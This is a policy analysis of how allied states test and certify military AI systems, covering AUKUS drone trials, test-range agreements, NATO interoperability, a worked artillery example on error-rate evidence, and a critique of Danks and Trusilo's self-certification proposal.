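To claim an error rate below 1%, testers need 299 pictures without an error for each pairing, or 2,691 for all nine. If one country then retrains its model in the field, testing the new version on all three drones takes another 897 pictures. Engineers could reduce these numbers by arguing that two of the drones have nearly identical cameras, but someone would have to check that argument.

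The partners, by contrast, need only nine flights to fly all nine pairings, so demonstrations of interoperability can progress much faster than assurance.

A common assurance standard would require allies to agree on details such as which images to test with, which errors to count, how many to allow, and who may stop a model from being loaded. The public accounts of the trials contain none of these details. A classified agreement may exist, but the published British and Australian policies leave approval to national officials.

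### AUKUS work in 2025 and 2026

Later trials were bigger and used more kinds of equipment. At Exercise Talisman Sabre in July 2025, the partners used the RAAIT technologies on air, land and sea vehicles to detect and delay a landing from the sea, with simulated strikes. Staff in Australia also operated a very large underwater vehicle that was in the UK (Royal Navy, *AUKUS nations look ahead to 2026*, 2026).

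During the same exercise, an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft used jointly developed algorithms for the first time. The algorithms analyse data from the three countries' sonobuoys, floating listening devices that aircraft drop to find submarines. The Australian Department of Defence says they help crews find submarines faster than human operators could alone. They may be Pillar II's most useful AI product so far, because they run on an aircraft that all three countries already fly. The department did not publish how often the algorithms raised false alarms or missed submarines.

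In late 2025, the partners tried about 30 new technologies on Australia's east coast in an exercise called Maritime Big Play. More than 200 people took part, including industry staff, who adapted their products during the exercise. Making changes this way improves a product quickly, but it makes the results harder to use as test evidence, because the version that succeeds may not be the one that failed earlier. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence tests cutting edge autonomous capabilities during AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026) reports that an Australian one-way attack drone struck a target at range.

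The most useful trial for assurance was the Army Warfighting Experiment, held on Salisbury Plain in March 2026. It lasted three weeks, including two weeks of preparation. Soldiers flew swarms of up to six drones over woodland, compared with two in earlier exercises. A British swarm sent what it found to a British server, which passed it directly to American and Australian servers.

The soldiers also improved the models by repeatedly checking their identifications, and finished with a series of assessed missions in near-continuous rain, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2026). The department gave no scores. Using more drones would not by itself make the evidence much stronger, because results from six drones photographing the same wood in the same rain are far from independent.

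Besides connecting their machines in the experiment, the three armies shared pictures for training their models and worked on common rules for what a swarm may do. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) calls agreeing those rules a key part of the experiment. If the armies wrote down where a swarm may search and when it must ask a human, they would have part of a shared definition of operating conditions, which testers need before they can start. Neither the rules nor the extent of the agreement is public.

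Hing-Wah Kwok, of Australia's defence science agency, said the partners could retrain models in the field and rapidly exchange them "through common standards". This is the clearest public reference to common standards in the AUKUS work on AI. He was talking about exchange, so he probably meant standards for the formats and interfaces that let one country's drone run another's model. A model can meet those standards even if it is badly trained.

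Rapid exchange also makes the national checks harder to carry out. Under the British directive, a team that retrains a model must test its old skills as well as its new ones, and a responsible officer must be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy. If an Australian team retrains a model at noon and a British drone is due to fly with it at two, both checks have to fit into two hours. The partners could automate much of the testing by requiring every new version to pass a test on a fixed set of pictures, but they would first have to agree on the set.

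The trials have continued, with underwater vehicles off Hawaii in July 2026 and a demonstration of crewed and autonomous systems off California in October (Singsit, 2026, *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California*). Some observers think there have been enough demonstrations. *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), a brief by Bryce Barros for the Australian think tank ASPI, argues that the partners should start from a shared military problem and measure success by performance against agreed requirements and by the time it takes to field something. Barros is mainly worried about delivery, but his proposal would also help with safety, because testers in all three countries would be working to the same requirements.

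Other parts of Pillar II already have more formal joint testing. The partners have a written project arrangement for hypersonic test flights and share facilities for them. In the summer of 2025, scientists brought four Australian and four American atomic clocks to a laboratory in Washington and compared them. Clocks are easy to compare because everyone agrees on what a good one does. The partners can rank models that look for tanks only after choosing the test pictures and deciding whether a missed tank is worse than a false alarm.

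### Agreements to exchange research and data

Many bilateral agreements predate AUKUS and specify who may send what to whom. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021), a study for the Washington research centre CSET, reviewed those the Pentagon already had and argued that it could use them for AI without negotiating new ones.

These agreements can involve partners earlier than arms sales do. DSCU (2024), a US government textbook, explains that the American sales programme mostly offers systems that US forces already use, while armaments cooperation also covers research, testing and production. A research partner may therefore have been present when a drone was tested, whereas a buyer of the finished drone has to ask the seller what the testers found.

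Before two defence ministries exchange data, they usually sign a general memorandum on buying and developing equipment. They can then add a data exchange annex, which lists the technical information each side may send, including classified research. Officials and engineers start exchanging files only after the annex is in place.

Stanley-Lockman cites as a precedent a 1970 American-Israeli annex that covers software development methods and ways of testing new technology. She suggests starting with such subjects because they are less sensitive than raw sensor data. In the artillery case, state A could first send state B its rules for labelling pictures and its definition of an error. State B's analysts would then at least know what "3 errors in 500 pictures" means, even if they never saw the pictures.

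An annex permits governments to exchange data but does not guarantee that they will. Companies often own the data, and a government then needs the company's consent to share it. If state A bought its model from a firm that treats the training images as a trade secret, a memorandum between ministries may not give state B access to them.

One technical workaround is *federated learning*, in which each country trains a shared model on its own computers and passes on the resulting changes to the model instead of the pictures. In 2021 Stanley-Lockman cited an estimate that this takes ten times as much computing as training on data in one place. It also makes assurance harder, because a country cannot check the labels on pictures it never receives.

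Some bilateral work on AI has started with less sensitive subjects. In 2019 the Pentagon's AI centre and Singapore's defence science agency agreed to work together on AI for disaster relief. Britain and the United States have jointly funded academic research on how people and machines work in teams. Both are sensible places to build trust, although few people will try to deceive a model that maps floods.

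### Agreements to use each other's test ranges

The United States also has agreements specifically for testing. In fiscal year 2024 it had 12 bilateral memorandums and two multilateral ones, according to the annual report of DOT&E, the operational test director's office. One multilateral agreement is with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The other, signed in January 2021, is with France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom.

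In 2021 Stanley-Lockman called the lack of Asian partners the programme's most obvious weakness. Japan has since joined. On 20 March 2024 it signed a memorandum with DOT&E that allows test and evaluation projects between Japan and the United States (DOT&E 2024).

A memorandum makes testing possible, but the partners also sign a project agreement for each piece of work. These agreements can set up a working group to exchange information, allow the transfer of test equipment, arrange a joint test, or let one country use the other's range. The director signed 16 in fiscal year 2024, in addition to 17 already running. A visiting country pays each time it uses a range, so no one has to fund a shared one.

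Suppose state A trained its model on pictures of dry farmland in summer, and state B has a range that is under snow for four months a year. State A pays for a week there, parks civilian lorries in many different places and photographs them from its drone. If it collects 299 suitably independent pictures and the model makes no errors on them, state A has filled a gap in its evidence. Stanley-Lockman adds that good results in an unfamiliar place can also help politically, by persuading allies that the system does more than pass its home country's tests.

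State B has still agreed only to the use of its land. State A chooses the pass mark and may withhold the worst results, since an outsider could use them to fool the model. Stanley-Lockman expected allies to hesitate to share test data for this reason. If state B later wants to buy the drone, nothing in the public descriptions of these agreements obliges it to accept state A's results.

Repeated use may still bring national methods closer together. In its report for 2019, DOT&E listed standardising test and analytical procedures among the benefits. Teams that have tested on the same range and discussed whether an undetected, half-hidden lorry counts as a miss are more likely to score it the same way next time.

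It is unclear how much of this testing involves AI. DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2020 lists autonomous systems among the technologies that countries may test abroad, along with hypersonic vehicles and cyber defences. The agreement with Japan and the two multilateral ones are general enough to cover AI, but they do not seem to set any requirements for testing it. Stanley-Lockman proposed working groups under these agreements to write common testing practices for AI, including how to document data and test a model against deliberate deception, but the Pentagon does not appear to have announced any such groups.

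Capacity may also be a problem. In 2025, Hegseth halved the staff of the director who signs the project agreements. The effect on the international programme is not public, but negotiating with a foreign ministry seems easy to postpone when American weapons are waiting to be tested.

The United States also tests equipment developed by allies, through its Foreign Comparative Testing programme. Over about 40 years, 280 of the programme's projects led to purchases. These results are good for interoperability, and they came from the United States' own tests of foreign products.

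### Exchanging people

Test files leave out a lot that a visitor would notice, such as that the testers always go home before dusk. Test and evaluation agreements let the Pentagon send staff to work in foreign facilities, and there are also less formal exchanges. Stanley-Lockman mentions a British liaison officer in the Pentagon's innovation unit, a Dutch officer in its AI centre, and a group of senior air force officers from the United States, Britain and France that has discussed AI.

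Personnel exchanges are flexible, but what an officer learns can be lost when the officer leaves. The American programme for exchanging engineers and scientists is not meant for transferring technical data, so an engineer might understand an ally's test method well but be unable to bring home the results. A ministry that is short of AI experts, as Britain's is, will also find it hard to lend one to Canberra for two years.

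### The AI Partnership for Defense

Some allied cooperation on military AI involves no equipment. In 2020 the Pentagon's AI centre launched the AI Partnership for Defense, a forum for defence officials from democratic countries. Stanley-Lockman thought it was well placed to bring together policies and procedures for responsible AI because it included countries that have no defence treaty with the United States.

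A forum like this can help a small ministry avoid writing its rules from scratch, but it does not certify systems or open test ranges. The centre that ran it became part of a larger Pentagon office in 2022, and there seems to be no public record of the partnership's work in 2025 or 2026. It may have continued quietly, but it gives allied engineers no common test method that outsiders can read.

### The Political Declaration on military AI

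The broadest American-led text is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States announced in The Hague in February 2023. It contains ten measures and is not legally binding, as the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) explains.

Under the ninth measure, states should ensure that military AI undergoes "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" of its safety, security and effectiveness, within well-defined uses and for as long as the system exists. This is very close to NATO's reliability principle, which also sets no error rate. The measure usefully adds that when a system keeps learning, such as a drone model retrained in flight, states should ensure that critical safety features have not got worse, for instance by monitoring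 them.

Another measure is that methods, data sources and documentation should be transparent to and auditable by "their relevant defense personnel". The word "their" means that one state does not have to show its files to another, the same gap as in NATO's traceability principle. The endorsing states also promise to release "appropriate information" on how they carry out the measures, but with no set format or deadline, so two states' reports might be impossible to compare.

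Support for the declaration grew quickly. Wang's *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China* lists Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among those that had joined by mid-November 2023. By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed it, and the US State Department hosted delegates from 60 countries at a first plenary meeting. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that the endorsing states planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. Such groups could have made the declaration's sentence on testing more exact.

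The process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. In July 2026, Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* described the United States as having suspended its efforts, but neither article reports that it withdrew its endorsement. Other states can still follow the text, though the United States no longer calls the meetings as it used to.

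The suspension probably changes little about how the Pentagon tests drones, since the American directive and the June 2026 memorandum require testing anyway. American allies lose more, because they had a place to ask the United States, the main supplier of military AI, what it means by "rigorous". They now have to do so through AUKUS, NATO or their own embassies.

Other countries have continued a separate series of summits, known as REAIM, which the Netherlands began in 2023. Horowitz and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that only 35 countries endorsed the final document at the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, compared with about 60 at each of the earlier ones. The list of endorsers in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45, including Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea but not the United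 States. The AUKUS partners therefore no longer all endorse the same statements on military AI, though they exchange models within hours.

Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the REAIM summits take over some of the Declaration's work on helping armed forces adopt AI safely. This seems feasible, since middle-sized states have led REAIM from the start and Kenya plans to host the next summit in April 2027. Work that needs American test data would be harder. The current US administration voted against a UN resolution on military AI and stayed away from the talks that followed in June 2026, so it is unlikely to supply such data through a wider forum.

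### What each instrument shares

The table sorts these instruments and two of NATO's by what the participants share. "Acceptance" means that one state treats another's results as good enough for its own approval, also called mutual recognition.

| Instrument | Principles | Facilities | Methods | Data | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's six principles | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| NATO's DIANA test centres | Through NATO | Yes | No common AI criteria published | Not automatically | No |
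| AUKUS AI trials | In general terms | Yes | Some, through joint work | Models, pictures and sensor data | None announced |
| Data exchange annexes | No | No | If listed | If listed | No |
| Test and evaluation agreements | No | Yes | Some | Depends on the project | Not as a rule |
| Quality assurance memorandums | No | No | Some | Inspection findings | For inspections of suppliers |
| Personnel exchanges | No | Sometimes | Informally | Very little | No |
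| AI Partnership for Defense | Yes | No | Through discussion | No | No |
| Political Declaration and REAIM texts | Yes | No | No | No | No |

States share principles easily because a principle does not commit them to trusting any particular system. Test ranges are not much harder to share, since the owner gets paid and the visitor keeps control of the test. Governments have good reason to be slower to accept another state's test results, because doing so lets foreign testers make part of a decision that the accepting state will have to answer for.

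The exception in the last column resembles an existing practice. The United States has quality assurance memorandums with countries including Poland, Finland and South Korea, under which one government's inspectors can check a supplier's work on behalf of the other. An inspector in Poland can check a part for an American buyer because the contract specifies what the part must be like, and both governments can read it. The partners would have to write such a specification before they could do the same for a model that detects tanks.

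## Where differing national rules stop allied systems from working together

Without a shared specification for a tank-finding model, state B in the artillery case has to work out for itself how much it can rely on state A's approval. That can be very little, even if both states test carefully.

### The artillery case in numbers

State A's testers showed the model 299 independent pictures of civilian vehicles in desert daylight. The model classified none of them as a tank, so A approved it. The zero-failure bound gives A 95% confidence that the error rate in those conditions is below 1%. State B also has to fight in winter, and its rules require an error rate below 0.1% in snow and poor light. Showing this at the same confidence level takes 2,995 trials without an error.

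None of A's pictures shows snow, so none of them counts towards B's total. B therefore needs its full total, not just the 2,696 left after subtracting A's pictures.

The difference in thresholds matters even without the snow. Suppose the model's true error rate is 0.5%, five times B's limit. It has a 22% chance of classifying 299 pictures without an error (0.995^299), but only about one chance in three million of doing so for 2,995. Some models that would almost certainly fail B's test can therefore pass A's. But B's test also fails good models. A model with a true error rate of 0.02%, a fifth of B's limit, will make at least one error in 2,995 pictures about 45% of the time. B could allow one error, but would then need about 4,740 pictures.

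The first of B's four options is to repeat the test in its own conditions. If B borrows a drone and collects 50 suitably independent pictures a day, the test takes 60 days, or half of a four-month winter.

B could instead restrict how it uses the model, for example by accepting A's coordinates only in desert daylight. That would avoid the problem with snow, but A's 1% limit would still be ten times too high. B could add an analyst who checks each picture before the guns fire. If the analyst catches at least nine in ten of the model's mistakes, the limit falls from 1% to 0.1%. B could show that the analyst is this good with only 29 trials, if the analyst catches the mistake in every one. But each trial needs a picture that the model has wrongly called a tank, and A's test produced none. B would have to find such pictures elsewhere, such as among those that older versions of the model got wrong,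 and A may not want to share them. Even then, B could claim the combined limit with only 90% confidence, because either of the two limits behind it may be wrong.

If B refuses the coordinates altogether, it will never shell a bus because of A's model, but when A's drone finds a real tank, B cannot fire until its own scouts have seen it, and allied soldiers may die in the meantime.

Finally, a general in state B could accept the risk for one operation. The general could estimate that risk in the desert but not in winter. If A's drones photograph 5,000 civilian vehicles a day in the desert, the evidence is compatible with up to 50 false tank reports, compared with the five that B's rules tolerate. Some national rules limit this option. The British directive, for instance, forbids adopting AI when the assurance process leaves too much uncertainty.

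Suppose that B repeats the test, the model passes, and A then retrains it. B's 2,995 results are from the old version. If A releases a new version every month, a 60-day test will always end after A has replaced the version being tested.

B can avoid most of this work by keeping its winter pictures and testing each new version on them, which takes hours instead of weeks. This works only as long as A has not seen the pictures. If B tells A which ones the model got wrong and A trains on them, the model may learn those pictures without getting any better at snow, and an error-free result on the next test would be weak evidence that it had improved. B therefore has a good reason to hide its test data from A, even though it would like A to be more open.

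### Seven kinds of gap

In the artillery case, national rules differ on thresholds, operating conditions and retesting. They can differ in other ways too. The last column of the table separates problems seen in practice from those inferred only from the rules.

| Gap | What the two states disagree about | Has it stopped allies in practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Which weapons count as autonomous and need extra approval | Inferred from documents |
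| Evidence | How many tests, in which conditions, with how few errors | Inferred for AI, reported for security checks on ordinary IT |
| Secrecy | Who may see the test results and training data | Inferred for AI test files, observed for intelligence |
| Retesting | Which updates cancel an earlier approval | Inferred from documents |
| Law | Which treaties and statutes apply | Inferred from documents |
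| Human approval | Who must look at what before a strike | Inferred from documents |
| Supplier control | Who can change, limit or cut off the system | Observed for satellite links and access to advanced models, inferred for AI inside weapons |

Under the American Directive 3000.09, a weapon that picks its own targets is autonomous whether it attacks people or unoccupied radar stations. The European Defence Fund pays for joint military research in the EU but, according to the law firm CMS, not for systems that strike individuals without meaningful human control over the choice of target and the decision to attack. A drone that attacks only unoccupied radars could therefore fall outside the European restriction and still need approval from three senior officials in Washington.

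Neither Britain nor Australia publishes a numerical threshold for the test evidence it wants, so an ally cannot tell in advance whether its own evidence will be good enough. Ordinary IT gives some idea of the consequences. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology trade association, studied systems that handle information classified as RESTRICTED in multinational defence programmes. It found that differing rules on matters such as cloud hosting, encryption and system certification lead to repeated compliance work and delays. The finding is plausible, although the association's members pay for that work and so have an interest in complaining about it. Disputes over an AI system's error rates could be harder to settle than disputes over whether a system keeps information secret.

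**Secrecy.** The clearest observed case is from the war in Afghanistan, where separate national intelligence networks kept coalition members from seeing one another's data, according to Finabel (2026), a European organisation for cooperation between armies. The coalition then built the Afghan Mission Network, which gave troops from one NATO country their first formal way to view another's sensor feeds. Defense One's *NATO has built a cloud for Ukraine’s classified battle data* (2025) described agreeing on information-sharing policies as the last hurdle for that cloud. States will probably be even more careful with AI test files because the files would be valuable to an enemy.

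British rules on testing a model after an update are more exact than the American or Australian ones. The difference could affect NATO's Maven system. The Joint Warfare Centre reports that Maven supports any AI model, including those of the French company Mistral and the American company Meta, and that more are planned. If NATO replaced the language model behind a summarising tool, British staff might regard this as an update that needs fresh tests, while American staff might find that their weapons directive does not apply, since a summarising tool is probably not part of a weapon.

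A party to Additional Protocol I needs technical information to do its own review of a weapon bought from an ally, but other laws can make that information difficult to send. CMS notes that export controls may restrict transfers of AI software, models, training data and know-how, and that data protection law may apply to personal data. For example, if state A sells state B a system trained on pictures that show faces and number plates, B's lawyers may have a duty to ask for evidence that A's lawyers cannot quickly release.

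**Human approval.** Two states can both require human judgment and still fire on a target that nobody has checked. State A might let its model send coordinates without anyone checking the picture, because an officer in state B decides whether to fire. State B might let that officer fire without seeing the picture, on the assumption that someone in state A has checked it. The American directive does not rule this out, since it requires "appropriate levels" of judgment without prescribing who checks what. A stricter ally could also find that the system violates the ally's own principles, which would be a failure of ethical interoperability.

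**Supplier control.** The restrictions on Ukraine's use of Starshield in 2026 showed that access to a supplier's system can change during a war. Chatham House's *For NATO’s collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025) had already warned that drones and other advanced weapons might depend on American cloud services. Governments can also cut off access, and NSPM-11's vendor clause does not prevent them from doing so. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* describes how Washington alternated between export controls and wider allied access to the AI models best at finding security flaws.

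Suppliers can also set operating conditions. Republic World's *OpenAI Set to Bring AI Into NATO’s Classified Networks After Anthropic Exit* reports that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon allowed its models to run only in the cloud, partly to keep them out of devices that could become autonomous lethal weapons. An ally that used a model on those terms would have to test what its staff do when jamming cuts their connection to the cloud.

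*Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian think tank ICDS, recommends that European members reduce this dependence by building their own systems. That would give them more control over updates, but it could also leave allies with more national models to test.

### What Lynch and Vandier warned about

Major General Paul Lynch, a British Royal Marine and NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, gave the most specific official warning in a speech on 4 May 2026 at the GEOINT Symposium, a Colorado conference on intelligence from satellite pictures and maps. Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026) quotes the speech at length.

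Lynch asked the audience to imagine two NATO members, each with a national AI model trained on the country's own pictures, labelled according to its own conventions. The two countries send contradictory reports to the same NATO commander. Lynch asked which report the commander should use, and "with what confidence?"

Lynch's example was hypothetical, but even models that work correctly could contradict each other in this way. Suppose a field contains six tanks and four tracked troop carriers. If one country labels both kinds of vehicle as tanks and the other does not, their models can report ten tanks and six tanks from the same picture, and both will be correct under their own country's rules.

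Lynch called for agreed standards on how members train and document models, how reports attribute AI-assisted work, and which confidence thresholds are usable in each context. Agreeing on thresholds is harder than it sounds because two models can give the same score but differ in accuracy. Image-recognition models usually attach a score to each object, such as 0.9 for a probable tank, but that does not guarantee that the model is right nine times in ten. One country's model might be right 95% of the time at that score and another's only 70%. If NATO told commanders to use everything above 0.9, it would be applying two different safety standards without knowing it. Members would first have to check their models' scores against pictures with known answers.

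Press reports differ on what Lynch proposed. Military Times' *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (2026) paraphrases him as wanting one common AI model for national and commercial partners, which would require members to give up their own models for this work. Breaking Defense quotes him as asking for "common AI model documentation", which would only require members to describe their models in the same way. The direct quotation is better evidence and fits the rest of the speech.

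The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026) reported in November that Admiral Pierre Vandier had blamed outdated security policies for limiting the classified information that allies can share, and so for holding back NATO's use of AI. Vandier is Supreme Allied Commander Transformation, responsible for preparing NATO's forces for the future. Sputnik attributed the report to another publication, Rapporteur. However, a Russian-language report from a sister agency, ПРАЙМ's *СМИ* (2026), quotes the sentence as Rapporteur's own text, so "outdated" may be a journalist's word and not the admiral's.

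Russian state media have an obvious interest in making NATO look dysfunctional, but the report is consistent with what Vandier said the same month at NATO Edge, a conference in Izmir. The News International's *NATO warns of security risks as AI transforms modern warfare* (2026) quotes him as calling trust "the most important thing", including trust in data sharing, AI agents and decision-making tools.

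Lynch's warning was directly about assurance, since he asked about training data, documented assumptions and confidence. Vandier reportedly complained about classification, which matters for assurance mainly because test files can be classified too. Neither estimated how often these problems occur.

### Why nobody knows how large the gaps are

*Measuring Interoperability Within NATO* (Deni, MacLeod and colleagues, 2025) concludes that NATO cannot fully measure how well its members' forces work together, with or without AI. Exercises generate plenty of data, but NATO has no standard format for the data, so analysts struggle to compare one year or country with another.

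NATO also keeps a database of lessons from exercises and operations, with several hundred entries tagged as relevant to interoperability. Deni and colleagues found no structured way to extract those entries. Contributors mostly report what went wrong, so even a complete list would lack the number of attempts, which an analyst would need to work out how often allied systems fail to work together.

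The US Army has the most developed measuring tool. Trained observers at an exercise answer questions about areas such as command or artillery, and a spreadsheet converts the answers into scores. The British Army built a similar tool but stopped developing it for lack of resources. Deni and colleagues considered whether NATO could adopt the US tool and found several problems.

One problem is how the tool combines answers. NATO ranks interoperability from level 0, where forces cannot work together, to level 3, where they are fully integrated. The tool combines answers on this kind of scale with yes-or-no answers and tick-box lists, although they have no common unit. Averaging can mislead even when the answers use the same scale. If two armies score 3 for their radios and 1 for their rules on who may approve a strike, their average is 2, the same as for two armies that score 2 on both.

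A more serious problem for assurance is that most of the questions concern technology, and many give the best mark to a technical solution and a lower one to people working directly with each other. If state B's officer telephones state A's analysts to ask about a doubtful tank, the call could lower the score, even though it may be the only check anyone makes before the guns fire.

Observers have other duties at an exercise, and two observers may score the same event differently. Countries may resist scoring if they expect to do badly.

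The study does not cover AI assurance. To measure the seven gaps, observers would have to record something like how often officers declined to use an ally's AI output and whether missing test evidence was the reason. Deni and colleagues suggest a common data format that would let each country keep its own tool and questions. If NATO adopted such a format, adding a few questions about assurance should take little extra work.

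One aim of NATO's 2024 AI strategy is "growing interoperability between all AI systems throughout the Alliance", but NATO will have trouble judging its progress until it has a way to measure interoperability.

### Are networks and data formats the bigger problem?

Allied systems often cannot exchange data at all, and many officers would probably rank this more basic problem above all seven gaps. Deni and colleagues write that units in the field often describe technical problems as the hardest and most persistent, and that NATO has long lacked adequate secure voice and data links between its members.

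Tom Goffus, NATO's assistant secretary general for operations, said in November 2025 that members already had enough sensors to track many air threats, but that the data sat in incompatible systems (Inside Defense's *NATO official* (2025)). Posey and Stenzel (2024), in *Technology and Trust*, point out that AI programmers spend too much time making data compatible before a model can use them. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025) also sees little consensus across NATO on what a "sovereign" cloud is, which delays purchases and makes interoperability harder.

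I think the objection is right about the present. If A's message never reaches B's guns, the question of how A tested its model doesn't arise. Network faults probably stop far more cooperation today than assurance rules do.

Complaints from the field are a poor guide to the size of the assurance gaps. Everyone notices when a radio fails, but a false tank report looks exactly like a true one on an officer's screen. An officer who doesn't know that the model wasn't trained on data from snowy conditions has no reason to complain about that gap.

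Some of the officials who describe the network problem also doubt that it is technical. Goffus said that "this is not a technical problem" and blamed culture, among other things. In a June interview, Lynch argued that the real obstacle was data and trust (Kriening (2026), in *Space Café Radio*). Their remarks suggest that better equipment alone would leave much of the problem in place. However, both men were mainly talking about the willingness to share, so their remarks do not show that testing rules are to blame.

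The two problems also overlap, because data labels determine whether identifying a troop carrier as a tank counts as an error in a test. A common label list would therefore help engineers connect their systems and help testers compare their results.

Networks are also improving. In September 2026, Amazon's cloud business became the first provider approved to handle sensitive data for all NATO members, according to *NATO’s thumbs-up for AWS shows Europe still needs America* (Tucker, 2026). As such links spread, more of one ally's AI output will reach another's officers, who will have less time to ask how the AI was tested.

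## When one ally can rely on another's tests

Before an operation starts, state B must decide which of state A's systems its forces may rely on, and on what evidence. In 2022 the researchers David Danks and Daniel Trusilo proposed that state A do most of this work by certifying its own systems against state B's principles. Allies already rely on each other's checks of factories, military aircraft and secure computer products, and in each case someone other than the manufacturer does the checking.

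### The argument for self-certification

Danks and Trusilo call the problem *ethical interoperability*. Two states have it when a system built to one state's AI principles also satisfies those of the state that adopts it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Allies need to use one another's AI, either directly or by acting on its output.
2. Their defence organisations have adopted different principles for AI.
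3. An organisation should use an ally's system only if the system meets its own principles.
4. Information detailed enough to prove this is too sensitive for the ally to disclose.

If state B needs to be sure about state A's system but A won't let B inspect it, only A can check it. Danks and Trusilo conclude that A should certify its own system against B's principles.

The main example comes from the US Army's Project Convergence and involves two parts of the same government. In 2020 the Army linked its artillery to an intelligence system that searched satellite pictures for targets. The targeting data could reach the gunners in under twenty seconds. The Pentagon's principles require that people can switch off an AI system that behaves in unintended ways, but the intelligence agencies' principles did not mention this. As the agencies saw it, they only had to make sure the analysis was reliable.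 But the Army was in effect using an AI system that it might not have been able to stop. The system could therefore meet the intelligence agencies' principles but not the Pentagon's, even though the data link worked perfectly.

The example shows how a failure could happen, but it doesn't establish that one did. Danks and Trusilo acknowledge that the Pentagon had adopted its principles only six months before the experiment, and the intelligence agencies theirs only one month before. They also acknowledge that the Army may have had a way to disconnect the system.

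### Do the premises hold?

The first premise is strongest when allies share a model's outputs. State B can refuse to run State A's model on its own drones, but its officers may act on coordinates from State A without knowing that a model produced them.

The second premise is only partly true. Danks and Trusilo acknowledge that national lists of principles overlap a lot, and allies differ more in the layers below the principles. Ally A therefore learns little from a certificate that a system is "reliable" by B's principles until B tells A that its limit is 0.1%.

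Principles that demand sovereign control are harder to reconcile. Danks and Trusilo cite France, which wants to audit the algorithms and data it uses, and a 2020 method by Australian defence scientists that treats sovereign capability as part of trust. Under a strict reading, the Australian method would let Australian aircraft use data from an American AI system only if Australia had significant control over that system, which the United States would presumably never allow.

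They reply that a state with such a principle could hardly cooperate on AI under any scheme its allies used. They also think these states mostly want to avoid dependence, so a guarantee of continued access might satisfy them. That seems right for Australia, which has since exchanged models with its AUKUS partners. It works less well for France, because guaranteed access to a system doesn't let an auditor see the training pictures.

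The third premise is a moral claim. Without it, a state could avoid its own principles by getting an ally to build what it would not build itself. Britain already has a similar rule, which requires foreign AI to meet British policy. Danks and Trusilo do not resolve the difficult case of an emergency in which B's soldiers need a system that B has not been able to check.

To defend the fourth premise, they consider three amounts of information A could give B. The smallest covers only the technology, such as the model's scores on a standard set of pictures. This can't show whether people can stop the system, because the same software may be easy to switch off in one headquarters and hard in another. The second adds a description of the staff and procedures, which would show this. B would also need the third, which adds the system's history, because some principles concern the past, such as whether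 developers tested the system throughout its life. A would then be disclosing nearly everything about how it designed, trained, tested and used the system.

I think this is the weakest premise, because B rarely needs all of that at once. To judge reliability, B could start with the error rate, the number of trials, the operating conditions and the software version, which fit on a few lines. Those details are sensitive too, but governments share sensitive material when they expect to gain enough from it. The AUKUS partners, for example, have exchanged whole models and training images.

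The premise holds in a weaker form. Ally A can easily tell ally B that its model made no errors on 2,995 pictures, but B cannot verify this without the pictures and the results. Without access to both, the figure is also a kind of self-certification.

### How the scheme would work

The allies would first negotiate a list of cases that each considers unlikely to violate its own principles. Each case would combine a system, a use and a setting. A weather-forecasting model that explains its forecasts would be an easy case to agree on. State A would then check whether its system fits a case on the list and, if so, tell state B. Groups of allies could agree on different lists, so NATO's might differ from that of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

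The list would sort systems by their risk of violating principles rather than their risk of causing harm. Aegis, the US Navy's system for defending ships, can kill people, but Danks and Trusilo expect it to satisfy the principles of every country that uses it because people can understand and control it. Software that recommends staff for promotion doesn't kill anyone, but it could easily be biased and opaque.

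In the artillery case, the list might include spotting vehicles from a drone in desert daylight, with an officer who sees each picture before the guns fire. Ally A could not certify its model for winter, because it has never tested the model in snow.

One objection is that such lists would let states keep their separate principles and so remove the pressure to agree on a common standard. Danks and Trusilo answer that a common standard may be out of reach, and that in areas such as cybersecurity, negotiators have made progress mainly by agreeing on specific cases. No group of allies appears to have announced such a list.

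### Why believe a self-certificate?

State A has an interest in declaring its own system acceptable, but Danks and Trusilo give two reasons to expect it to be honest and careful. First, the certificate should take little extra work, because A has already collected most of the information for its own approval. Second, a false certificate could damage a valuable alliance.

The point about cost holds when the two states' tests are similar. In the artillery case, A would have to find snow and run a test ten times as large as its own to certify its model honestly. Certification therefore costs the most where the two states' rules differ most, which is also where B most needs a certificate.

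The threat to the alliance should deter lies, but it does much less to prevent mistakes. An engineer who believes the desert results will carry over to winter isn't deceiving anyone. The threat also works only if someone discovers the error. If B's guns hit a bus, investigators might blame old intelligence or a bad decision by the officer and never look at the model's test file.

In their conclusion, Danks and Trusilo leave open how much outside checking allies could combine with self-certification. One form of checking could be random audits. Suppose ally A certifies 20 systems, five of them wrongly. If ally B picks four of the 20 at random and tests them fully, it has a 72% chance of finding at least one of the five. If only one certificate is wrong, the chance falls to 20%. Such audits are therefore better at exposing a careless certifier than at catching a single bad system.

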